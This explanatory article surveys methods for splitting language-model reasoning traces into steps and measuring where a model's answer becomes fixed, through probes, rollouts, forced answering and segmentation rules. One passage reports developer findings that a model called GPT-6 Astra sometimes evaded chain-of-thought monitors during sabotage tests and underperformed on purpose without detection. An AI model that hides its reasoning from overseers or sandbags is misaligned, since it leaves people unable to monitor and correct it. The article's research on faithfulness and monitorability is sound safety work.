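# Splitting chain-of-thought reasoning into steps to find where a language model decides

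## Reasoning traces and the tools used to study them

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Given a competition mathematics problem, it may write a few thousand words of attempts, checks and corrections before a one-line answer. Researchers split traces into steps, such as sentences or paragraphs, measure how each step affects the outcome, and look for the point at which the model's answer (or its action, if the model can act) becomes fixed. They do this partly because safety researchers read traces to find out what a model is doing and why, which helps only to the extent that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

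A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the size of a short word. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, it takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. This loop generates the reasoning until the model produces a marker that closes it, then generates the answer in the same way. The model computes the answer from the question and the whole trace, so an early step can affect an answer that comes a hundred sentences later.

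The sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model in principle always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable tokens more often. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which sentences matter in mathematical reasoning, used a temperature of 0.6. At that setting, the same model can write two different traces for the same question and reach different answers. Researchers use this variation by stopping a trace at some point and repeatedly having the model continue from there to a final answer. Each complete continuation is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that end in a given answer estimates how probable that answer was from that point.

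### Inside the network

The network is a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer takes in a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and passes an updated list to the layer above. Each hidden state therefore belongs to one layer and one token position. Within each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and each head has its own pattern of which earlier tokens it draws on.

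A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, wanted to know whether a model was going to call a tool, meaning an external program such as a search engine or a calculator. They collected traces, took the hidden state x at one layer and one position, labelled each example by what the model went on to do, and fitted the weights w in

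ŷ = σ(w · x)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a result of 0.5 or more counts as "tool". They trained a separate probe for each pair of layer and position, taking every fourth layer and nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning ends. If a probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable at that layer and position. Decodability establishes that the information is there. It leaves open whether the model uses it.

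To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene by changing something and observing whether the outcome changes too. Esakkiraja and colleagues used an intervention called activation steering. They averaged the hidden states of examples that led to a tool call, subtracted the average of those that did not, and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden states of a running model. Other interventions block attention to a chosen sentence, or change the text rather than the network, for example by writing a mistake into one step and letting the model continue from there.

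The last tool is the judge, a second language model that labels or scores what the first one wrote. Bogdan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign each sentence to one of eight functions, including planning, computation and self-checking. Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare steered responses with unsteered ones. Both uses save people a lot of reading, but the labels are also model output, and a judge given only text has no access to hidden states or rollouts.

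### Why researchers work with steps

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, developed around the single forward pass. A researcher fixes an input, records the hidden states at each layer, and works out how they produce one output token. Bogdan and colleagues consider this framework too fine-grained for a model that takes its own output as input. The slides for *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) list five obstacles: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, non-differentiability, and the choice of a unit of analysis.

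Serial depth is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Within a fixed text, it can't exceed the number of layers, because attention lets a later token draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens only from one layer up to the next. A longer chain of dependent operations has to go through a sampled token, which re-enters the network at the bottom layer. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, has 48 layers, and its traces averaged 4,208 tokens, or roughly 200,000 layer updates per trace. A complete account of one forward pass would cover 48 of those updates, and any long calculation will have passed through the written text many times.

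A reasoning trace is one sample from all the traces the model could have written, so an explanation of it may only explain something that happened by chance. Sampling also causes a problem for the many interpretability techniques that use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if some internal value changed by a tiny amount. Choosing one token from a vocabulary is a discrete step and has no such derivative. Researchers therefore rely heavily on rollouts, which estimate influence by sampling many continuations.

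Macar and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought is to a reasoning model what the activations are to a forward pass. On this view, the steps serve as the intermediate quantities, and researchers study how they depend on each other and on the question. Sentences are a convenient size for this because the traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences of about 29 tokens each, and it is practical to examine 144 sentences individually but not 4,208 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues add that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps together. These arguments rest on convenience and plausibility, since nothing in the network marks the end of a sentence as the end of an operation.

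### The studies of 2023 and forced answering

Doubts about written reasoning predate reasoning models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints toward a particular answer to their prompts. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), the models often based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their chains of thought. A fluent, sensible trace can therefore omit what determined the answer.

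Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead interfered with the trace to see whether the answer changed. Their main test, now known in this field as forced answering, cuts a trace off after a given step and makes the model answer at once. They used a 175-billion-parameter model, eight multiple-choice tasks and 100 sampled traces per question. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, then prompted the model for the single most likely answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after two sentences out of five, the remaining three look post-hoc, meaning that the model had reached its conclusion before writing them.

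The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Lanham and colleagues summarized this effect as the area above a curve that plots agreement with the final answer against the portion of the trace the model has seen. An area of zero would mean that the trace never changed the answer. AQuA scored 0.44 and ARC Easy 0.02. The measure had little to do with whether reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest score at 0.26, though the chain of thought improved accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

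Lanham and colleagues cautioned that reasoning may be unfaithful even if it is not post-hoc, and that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful. Their traces had a mean of four sentences, so finding where in a trace the model decides was not yet much of a concern.

Forced answering is still used on much longer traces. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence, appended the opening words of a final answer, and sampled 100 answers at each cut. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues use a similar method, reading the model's scores for possible answers at the end of every step. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (January 2026) uses the crudest version, comparing the model's answer without reasoning to its answer after a full trace.

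That paper also states the method's main weaknesses. A changed answer shows that the reasoning was necessary, but not that its content caused the result, and asking for "only the answer" may trigger different processing from the kind being studied. Bogdan and colleagues point out that if the answer depends on a sentence the model reliably writes, but only late in the trace, every answer forced before that sentence will be wrong, even if an early step had already made the sentence inevitable. Forced answering measures what the model would answer if it had to stop, rather than the answer it would reach by continuing, which rollouts measure.

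### Three meanings of "where the model decides"

Researchers who say they have found where a model decides may mean a place in the text, a layer and position in the network, or a change in the probability of an outcome.

A place in the text is the most intuitive of these. One problem in *Thought Anchors* asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace first heads toward 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. At sentence 13 the model turns to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer jumps. Forced answering misses the jump, presumably because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. So even a claim about a place in the text should specify the test used. Scalena and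 colleagues, using their own test, report a "commitment boundary", a sharp transition to a stable and confident answer. The transition often takes a single step and comes well before the reasoning ends.

Esakkiraja and colleagues instead locate a decision inside the network. Their probes predicted the tool call from the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random "tool" example above a random "no tool" example, so 0.5 is guessing.) This early reading agreed with the reading at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so it changed in just under 20% of cases. Results differ for other models and tasks. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that may act or abstain, probes did no better than a text-only baseline through the first three-quarters of the trace,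 then reached 0.976 at the end. A more basic objection, raised by Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, is that a probe for the answer may be detecting the word the model is about to write, which is sometimes the answer and sometimes a candidate it will reject.

Du and colleagues estimate the probability of an outcome from rollouts before and after each step. In their example from one geometry solution, two self-checking steps look equally important on the page. The first raises the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and the probability of the model's eventual answer doesn't move. The second raises the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A, and the probability goes from about 52% to about 94%. Defining a decision as a change in probability has the advantage of giving it a size, but it doesn't guarantee a single location, since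 a trace may contain several such jumps or none. When Du and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onward. If those answers have a point of decision in this sense, it mostly lies before the trace begins.

### Access to models

The models in these studies are small. Du and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Esakkiraja and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, Han and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Bogdan and colleagues used one with 14 billion. All have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The methods more or less require this, because probes and steering need the hidden states, and rollouts require resuming a trace from any point, exactly as the model left it. A researcher who receives only finished text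 from a company's server can't use these methods. This matters because Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that activations contain more information than the text about which steps are important.

The computation required is another reason to study smaller models. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences takes 14,400 continuations. Du and colleagues used only 50 per step, and for the thinking model they still had to drop responses of more than 600 steps, which left 81% of the responses. Lanham and colleagues could work with a much larger model because nearly all of them were at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They also found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks, so findings from a 4-billion-parameter model may not hold for the largest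 ones.

Most public information about the largest models comes from their developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on September 3, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is, roughly, how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace. Astra has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors in tests, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that the evidence came largely from such adversarial tests, and that it had seen no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text.

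Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* cites the accompanying system card, in which Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some successful simulated attacks involved only tool calls and no reasoning tokens, so their traces have no reasoning steps to split. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

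Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which passes hidden states through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several AI safety experts, less because of Astra itself than because other companies might take the technique further, until humans could no longer understand their models' reasoning steps. Looping increases the serial depth of a single forward pass, so a model could do more of its work between written tokens.

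## What counts as one step

Segmentation, the rule or model that splits a reasoning trace into steps, comes before any measurement because researchers can only resample, block or label the units it produces. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for stopping a model's reasoning early, reviews the available methods and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Some researchers cut traces at the ends of sentences, at blank lines or at phrases such as "Wait". Others cut where the model was unsure what to write next or where its attention changed, or have a second language model choose the boundaries.

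Nearly all of these methods use the same notation. A trace is a sequence of tokens y₁, …, yₙ, and a segmentation picks positions r₀, r₁, …, r_T in it, with r₀ at the start and r_T at the end. Step i is the stretch of tokens from r_{i−1} to r_i. The methods differ in how they pick the positions.

### One trace split three ways

Suppose a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 2F has, and writes this invented trace:

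> 2F has two base-16 digits, so that makes 8 binary digits. But leading zeros don't count.
>
> Let me convert to decimal instead. 2 × 16 + 15 = 47.
>
> 47 is between 32 and 63, so the answer is 6.

Splitting at sentence boundaries gives five steps, and splitting at blank lines gives three. A third rule cuts just before any token where the model's next-token entropy is high. Entropy here is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

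summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token. H is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. Suppose it is high at "But", where the model could have gone straight to an answer, and at "decimal", where it could have written "binary".

| Rule | Steps | Where "Let me convert to decimal instead" ends up |
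|---|---|---|
| Sentence boundaries | 5 | Alone |
| Blank lines | 3 | In one step with "2 × 16 + 15 = 47" |
| High entropy | 3 | Cut in two: "Let me convert to" closes one step and "decimal instead" opens the next |

This model gets the right answer because it changes its plan, and only the sentence rule makes that change a separate step. The blank-line rule puts the new plan and the calculation in one step, so a researcher can measure only their combined importance. The entropy rule starts the new step after "Let me convert to", so resampling that step tests the choice of decimal over other things to convert to, but not the decision to convert.

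### Rules that use only the text

Sentence splitting needs only the text and a list of sentence-ending characters. Bogdan and colleagues use it, and the steps in their published transcript of the 66666 problem are uneven. "Hmm, let's see." and "So, the number is:" each count as a full step, and the expression that follows the latter is another. When the model later rechecks its conversion to decimal, the five multiplications take up five steps and the additions four more, though a person might well call the whole recheck one step. Belkhiter and colleagues object more generally that a step in complex mathematical reasoning usually takes several sentences.

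The most common choice is to split a trace at blank lines. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses several language models to look for errors in a trace, states that the vast majority of the literature does this. It takes no extra work, and reasoning models tend to put blank lines between thoughts unprompted. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends the practice by citing PRM800K, a large dataset of mathematical solutions whose steps are separated by newlines and graded by people. The paper takes this grading as a sign that paragraph breaks often fall where one subgoal gives way to another, but it acknowledges that direct validation of any segmentation is limited.

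Splitting at blank lines can separate text that belongs together. Wang and colleagues list boundaries that fall in the middle of a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. *StepWiser* (2025) adds that an explanation and the equation it explains often end up in different steps. In one trace from *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of what reasoning models do at each step, the model writes that two conditions must hold, then lists them. That statement is step 52, and the conditions are steps 53 and 54.

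Wang and colleagues fix some of this by splitting at a blank line only if it follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. That keeps most code and algebra in one piece. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the announcement ends in a colon, so this rule would join it to the first condition, but it would still cut off the second. The results of *Reasoning Jury* don't test this rule, because Wang and colleagues scored their system on the benchmarks' own step boundaries.

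Paragraph length also depends on the model. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), the format of a trace follows the format of the model's training data, so the same splitting rule can produce large steps from one model and small ones from another. Belkhiter and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on training problems from the MATH dataset and split its traces at blank lines, which gave steps averaging 34 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues studied the same model in *Thought Anchors*, where sentences averaged 29 tokens. The two studies used different selections of problems, but the gap is small enough that "sentence-level" and "paragraph-level" may describe almost the same unit for this model.

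Marker phrases are a third way to split the text. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, a method for training models to reason more briefly, use three groups of phrases, which signal confusion (such as "Wait"), continued reasoning (such as "First") or a summary (such as "Therefore"). They merge segments shorter than a minimum length, but always keep a segment that opens with a confusion phrase separate from the text before it. Their reason is that such segments often start redundant checking, which is easier to detect and penalize in isolation.

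This suits their purpose, but it builds an expectation about which steps are redundant into the boundaries. A study that used the same rule to test whether hesitations matter would compare isolated hesitations with merged blocks of everything else. The method also depends on its list of phrases. The invented trace about 2F contains none of the three words quoted above, so splitting on those words alone would leave it as a single step.

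Some researchers prompt the model to mark its own steps, either by numbering them or by writing a special symbol between thoughts. Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable because models aren't trained to do it, and the extra tokens require more computation. The formatting instructions may also change the trace that researchers want to study.

### Boundaries from inside the model

Belkhiter and colleagues attribute entropy-based splitting to Liu and colleagues (2025), and criticize it for often cutting between equations and for requiring access to the model's internals. The method is appealing because a high-entropy token marks a place where the reasoning could have gone another way, which is closer to a decision than a full stop is. But entropy is also high when the model is choosing between "So" and "Thus", where nothing depends on the choice. A cut at high entropy therefore identifies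 an open choice of words, and it takes rollouts to find out whether that choice affects the answer.

Researchers can also use attention to group sentences into steps. In their case study of the 66666 problem, Bogdan and colleagues divided the text into larger chunks, each starting at a sentence that receives unusually strong attention from later ones. Sentences 13 to 19 set up the conversion to decimal, 20 to 33 carry it out, 34 to 41 find the number of binary digits, and 42 to 45 state the conflict with the earlier answer of 20. These chunks are much closer to what a person would call the steps of the solution.

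The method needs the attention weights of every head. A sentence's position in the trace also affects its score in two opposing ways. A late sentence has more earlier sentences competing with it for attention, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues corrected for this only minimally, though they found no sign that it invalidated their results. They averaged attention over sentences before looking for patterns, so a chunk could only begin where a sentence began, and their chunks therefore aren't an independent check on sentence splitting.

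### Asking a language model to split the trace

A language model can recognize that an explanation and the equation after it belong together, which no punctuation rule can do. *StepWiser* therefore sets out criteria for a good step, has a language model split a first batch of traces accordingly, and trains the reasoning model on the results to mark its own steps as it writes. This produces fewer, more complete steps. Having fewer matters because the method then grades each one, which takes a lot of compute.

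Wang and colleagues considered using a language model to split traces for *Reasoning Jury* but decided against it for two reasons. Splitting the same long trace again can produce different steps. More seriously, in their view, the splitter may alter the text while copying it. This can invalidate the methods in this field, because rollouts and hidden states depend on the exact text, and a reworded step has no counterpart in the original run. Wang and colleagues would have preferred a model trained specifically for segmentation, but they had none, so they split at punctuation followed by a blank line.

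Other groups have tried to stop the alterations. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instructs the splitter to keep repetitions and hesitations, not to merge similar steps, and not to judge whether a step is useful. But its output format has the splitter fill in what the reasoning model "is doing in this exact moment", which can lead the splitter to describe the step instead of copying the original words. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) more strictly requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the trace character for character. A short program can check this and reject any split that fails.

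*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) prevents the language model from changing the trace's text while splitting it. A program first cuts the trace into fragments at sentence-ending punctuation and line breaks, and the language model only inserts step markers between fragments. It can still place the markers differently on another run, so the instability that worried Wang and colleagues remains. Steps also can't begin in the middle of a fragment.

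### Labels for what a step does

Once they have the steps, many researchers label each one by its function in the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues adapted their labels from a framework by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. Their version has eight categories, with these shares of the sentences in their 20 traces:

| Label | What the sentence does | Share |
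|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Carries out algebra or arithmetic | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, a formula or a detail of the problem | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | States or chooses a course of action | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarizes intermediate results | Part of the other 14.6% |
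| Self-checking | Verifies earlier steps | Part of the other 14.6% |
| Problem setup | Restates or interprets the question | 2.4% |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | 0.7% |

GPT-4o assigned the labels. It received the problem and the whole trace as numbered sentences, and for each sentence it returned labels and a list of the earlier sentences that sentence drew on. A ninth label, "unknown", was for sentences that fitted none of the others. The prompt allowed several labels per sentence, but the analysis gives each sentence only one.

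The plan generation and uncertainty management categories overlap. The prompt defines plan generation as stating or deciding on a plan, but lists "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management. "Let me convert to decimal instead" fits both definitions. So does sentence 13 of the 66666 trace, the turn toward the correct answer, which begins with "Alternatively" and which GPT-4o labelled as plan generation. GPT-4o gave the same label to sentence 66, "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted", although it explains a discrepancy and contains no plan. Bogdan and colleagues compare the average importance of the categories, so borderline labels like these affect which category a sentence's importance counts toward. Models given the same steps only partly agree on such labels.

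There is some evidence that the labels follow real differences. Bogdan and colleagues trained a probe to predict a sentence's label from the average of its hidden states in the last layer, with no problem split between the training and test data. The probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.71. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the categories, with 1 as a perfect score. The probe was most accurate on problem setup and final answers, and sometimes confused categories with related functions. But it may be relying on vocabulary, since a sentence that contains "Wait" or an equals sign is easy to classify without knowing its role in the argument.

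Researchers also disagree about how many kinds of step there are. Belkhiter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 6,897 steps, split at blank lines, without giving it a list of labels. It produced 162 distinct labels for one model's traces and 179 for another's, which the researchers merged by hand into 13 categories. Chen and colleagues use 17 categories drawn from logic, education theory and psychology, arranged in five groups. When they repeated their analysis with only the five groups, some patterns vanished. For example, guessing at hypotheses and recalling analogies both come later in traces that end in a wrong answer, but their group, "suggestion", takes up almost the same share of correct and incorrect traces. Chen and colleagues present the 17 categories as a useful level of detail and don't claim it is the only valid one.

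### Whether results survive a different segmentation

Chen and colleagues also tested their choice of unit. They split at blank lines and labelled 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, some by hand and most with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Exactly one of the 17 labels applied to 82.2% of the steps, about 16% had two, and about 2% had more. They then took 100 traces at random and split them by sentence as well:

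| On the same 100 traces | Blank lines | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Units with exactly one label | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Average units per trace | 111.7 | 182.3 |

Sentence splitting made the steps purer but required 1.63 times as much labelling. Purity alone doesn't show which unit is better, because smaller pieces of text will almost always contain fewer functions each. Purity also depends on which traces are used. Before sentence splitting, these 100 traces were nine points below the whole corpus's 82.2%, so the choice of traces changed purity more than half as much as the choice of splitting rule did.

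The overall distribution of labels stayed broadly similar. The share of deductive reasoning rose by 6.15%, and that of information organization, which covers restating and arranging earlier results, fell by 3.34%. Chen and colleagues expected this, because a long derivation that counted once as a paragraph now counts once for every sentence in it. But the drop in information organization is nearly as large as the difference behind one of their main findings, that this label's share is about four percentage points higher in correct traces than in incorrect ones. If changing the unit affects correct and incorrect traces equally, the finding still holds, but someone comparing two studies that used different units could easily mistake a difference in segmentation for a difference between models.

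A worse case comes from Cochran (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a preregistered reproduction (Cochran published the analysis plan before running it) of work by Zhao. Earlier that year, Zhao had reported that a model is more likely to be right if its uncertainty about the answer falls at every step. Zhao stopped the trace at each step boundary, sampled five short continuations, and computed the entropy of the five answers, so the segmentation determines how many measurements each trace gets and where they fall. Zhao cut at markers such as "Step 1:" where the model wrote them, whereas Cochran cut at blank lines and allowed at most eight steps.

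Cochran excluded any problem whose trace gave fewer than two usable steps. Across four models and two sets of mathematics problems, the exclusion rate ranged from 0.0% to 14.0%. It was highest for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where 185 of 1,319 were excluded. The exclusions arose because the prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the splitter cut only at blank lines, so a trace that followed the prompt exactly counted as a single step. Cochran examined 100 Mistral traces more closely, and all 14 of the excluded ones had at least two steps when split at every line break.

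The splitting rule also skewed results on the problems that were not excluded. The median Mistral trace had 2 units under the blank-line rule and 8 under the line-break rule; the medians for Qwen2.5-7B were 7 and 25. Around half of Qwen's traces on MATH-500, a harder set, had eight units or more, and the eight-step limit merged everything from the eighth onward into one step, however long. Mistral's uncertainty fell steadily in 69.3% of its GSM8K traces, compared with 56.3% for Qwen, partly because a trace with only two or three measurements has few chances to fail the test. The one reasoning model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation with long traces, passed on only 17 of 1,319 problems.

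Even so, Cochran found the same main effect as Zhao. On Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in both studies, traces with steadily falling uncertainty were more accurate than the others by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, compared with Zhao's 11.5 and 33.3. The proportion of traces that met this condition differed more between the studies, at 56.3% and 14.6% compared with Zhao's 68.1% and 27.0%. The protocols also differed in sampling temperature and other ways, so these gaps can't be attributed to segmentation alone. Cochran planned to isolate the effect of segmentation by rerunning the experiment with a different splitting rule, but hasn't done so.

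Researchers have no independent record of where one step of reasoning ends, and the methods above disagree even on a trace of five sentences. This supports the objection that no segmentation is correct. The usual reply is that a result doesn't need the correct segmentation if it holds when the segmentation changes. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* explicitly takes this position and tests alternative splits to support its use of blank lines as step boundaries.

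The reply works well for claims about averages over many traces, such as Zhao's effect. How much support it gives depends on how different the alternative splits are. A blank line usually falls at the end of a sentence, so moving from paragraphs to sentences mostly adds boundaries and leaves the old ones in place. Entropy-based cuts would be a harder test, because they can fall anywhere. A result that fails the test may still be true if the claim specifies the scale. Chen and colleagues note that information organization often works at the level of a paragraph, and a pattern like that may be real but not show up at another scale.

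This reply does less to support claims about where a model decides, because changing the segmentation changes the list of possible places. At best, the steps picked out under different rules overlap, and the decision lies somewhere inside the overlap. In the 66666 problem, sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, but the decision may happen in only part of that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives that the model wrote when resampled at that position. Three of them begin "Let me try converting the". Two of these continue with "number" and led to the correct answer, while the third continues with "first few digits to binary" and led to a wrong one. These three diverge at the sixth word, which a sentence-level method can't detect, but with one rollout printed for each, this is only an illustration.

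## How much one step changes the outcome

To catch a divergence in the middle of a sentence, researchers have to resample at single tokens. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this before the sentence-level studies, using OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. At each position in a response, they took every next token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5% (ten at most), put each one in place in turn, and sampled 30 continuations from it. The distribution of final answers at position t is then

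o_t = Σ p(w) · o_{t,w}

summed over those tokens w, where p(w) is the model's probability for w and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers among the continuations that begin with w.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, the most likely answer by far was Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. In an arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. Abrupt changes like these appeared in 63% of responses when the task was to join the last letters of four names, and in none when the task was to track coin flips.

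The method used about a million tokens per response, even though GPT-3.5's responses were short. For a reasoning trace of 4,208 tokens, sampling 30 continuations at each position would require about 126,000 continuations, even without trying any alternative tokens. Resampling at only one position per sentence takes far less compute.

### Three measures from *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues compare distributions of final answers using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

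D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over every answer a. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q can change the result. Each of their three measures either puts the distribution without the sentence first and the distribution with it second, or compares the answers just before and just after the sentence.

Forced-answer importance is the divergence between the answers a model gives when forced to answer just before a sentence and just after it. Resampling importance instead compares 100 rollouts from each of those two points.

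Resampling importance has a drawback. A rollout that starts just before a sentence may begin with the same sentence again, or a paraphrase of it, and then it provides little information about what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactual importance leaves those rollouts out. If S is the original sentence and T is the one that takes its place,

importance(S) = D( p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

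Bogdan and colleagues use a small embedding model to decide whether T differs from S. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They count two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of all resampled sentences count as different regardless of their meaning.

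The same rollouts can also show how a sentence S affects a later sentence F. The effect is the probability that F appears (in roughly the same words) when S is present, minus the probability that it appears when a different sentence replaces S. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. After reaching a difference of 89, it wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go back through each step. A calculation earlier in the trace lowered that probability by 0.16.

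### The base-16 problem

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each chosen problem, 20 in total, and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. This selection makes sense because no step can have much effect on the outcome of a problem that the model always gets right, but their averages therefore describe problems chosen for being uncertain.

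The problem about the number of binary digits in 66666 is one of the ten. The share of rollouts that end in the correct answer, 19, declines steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model settles on its first answer, 20.

The share of correct rollouts jumps only at sentence 13, where the model switches to decimal. A reader would probably credit the correction to sentence 12, where the model rightly proposes to check the result by converting the number, or at least by looking for a leading zero. One alternative sampled in place of sentence 13 reads "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110." This shows the leading zero, but that rollout still ended in a wrong answer. Converting to decimal probably works better because it lets the model find the number's length without noticing the zero.

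Forced answers at this point have an accuracy of zero, and the model doesn't write "19" until sentence 41. Researchers using only forced answers would place the change somewhere in the calculation, long after it appears in the rollouts.

Across the 20 traces, sentences that carry out calculations have the highest forced-answer importance on average, while planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty have the highest counterfactual importance. This fits the objection to forced answering, since an earlier plan may already have made a calculation inevitable.

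### Advantage

Du and colleagues use a simpler quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains models through rewards. Let V be the probability of some chosen outcome just before a step, and Q the probability just after it. The advantage of the step is

A = Q − V

The outcome can be a correct answer or whatever answer the original trace gave. Du and colleagues call the advantage toward the original answer self-advantage. They use it for most of their analyses because it describes what the model did, whether or not its answer was correct.

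Advantage can be positive or negative, so it distinguishes a step that helps from one that hurts. KL divergence can't, because it is never negative. Du and colleagues add that probability moving between irrelevant answers can inflate the divergence. In the base-16 problem, a sentence that made some rollouts answer 24 instead of 20 would have positive resampling importance even if the share answering 19 stayed the same.

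The measures also differ on steps that the model was almost certain to take. Suppose a step leads to success in 80% of rollouts, and any alternative leads to success in 40%. If the model takes the step half the time, the probability of success beforehand is

V = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

and the advantage is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. If the model takes the step 95% of the time, V is 0.78 and the advantage is only 0.02. The difference between taking the step and not taking it is 0.40 in both cases. With success and failure as the only two outcomes, the counterfactual importance is

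D = 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 0.38 nats

| | Model takes the step 50% of the time | Model takes the step 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Resampling importance | 0.10 nats | 0.001 nats |
| Counterfactual difference | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual importance | 0.38 nats | 0.38 nats |
| Alternatives expected in 100 rollouts | 50 | 5 |

Du and colleagues prove that, in general, if the model takes the step with probability π, the counterfactual difference equals A / (1 − π). Here that gives 0.20 / 0.5 and 0.02 / 0.05, which are both 0.40. The proof only requires writing V as a weighted average of the outcomes with and without the step, as in the calculation above.

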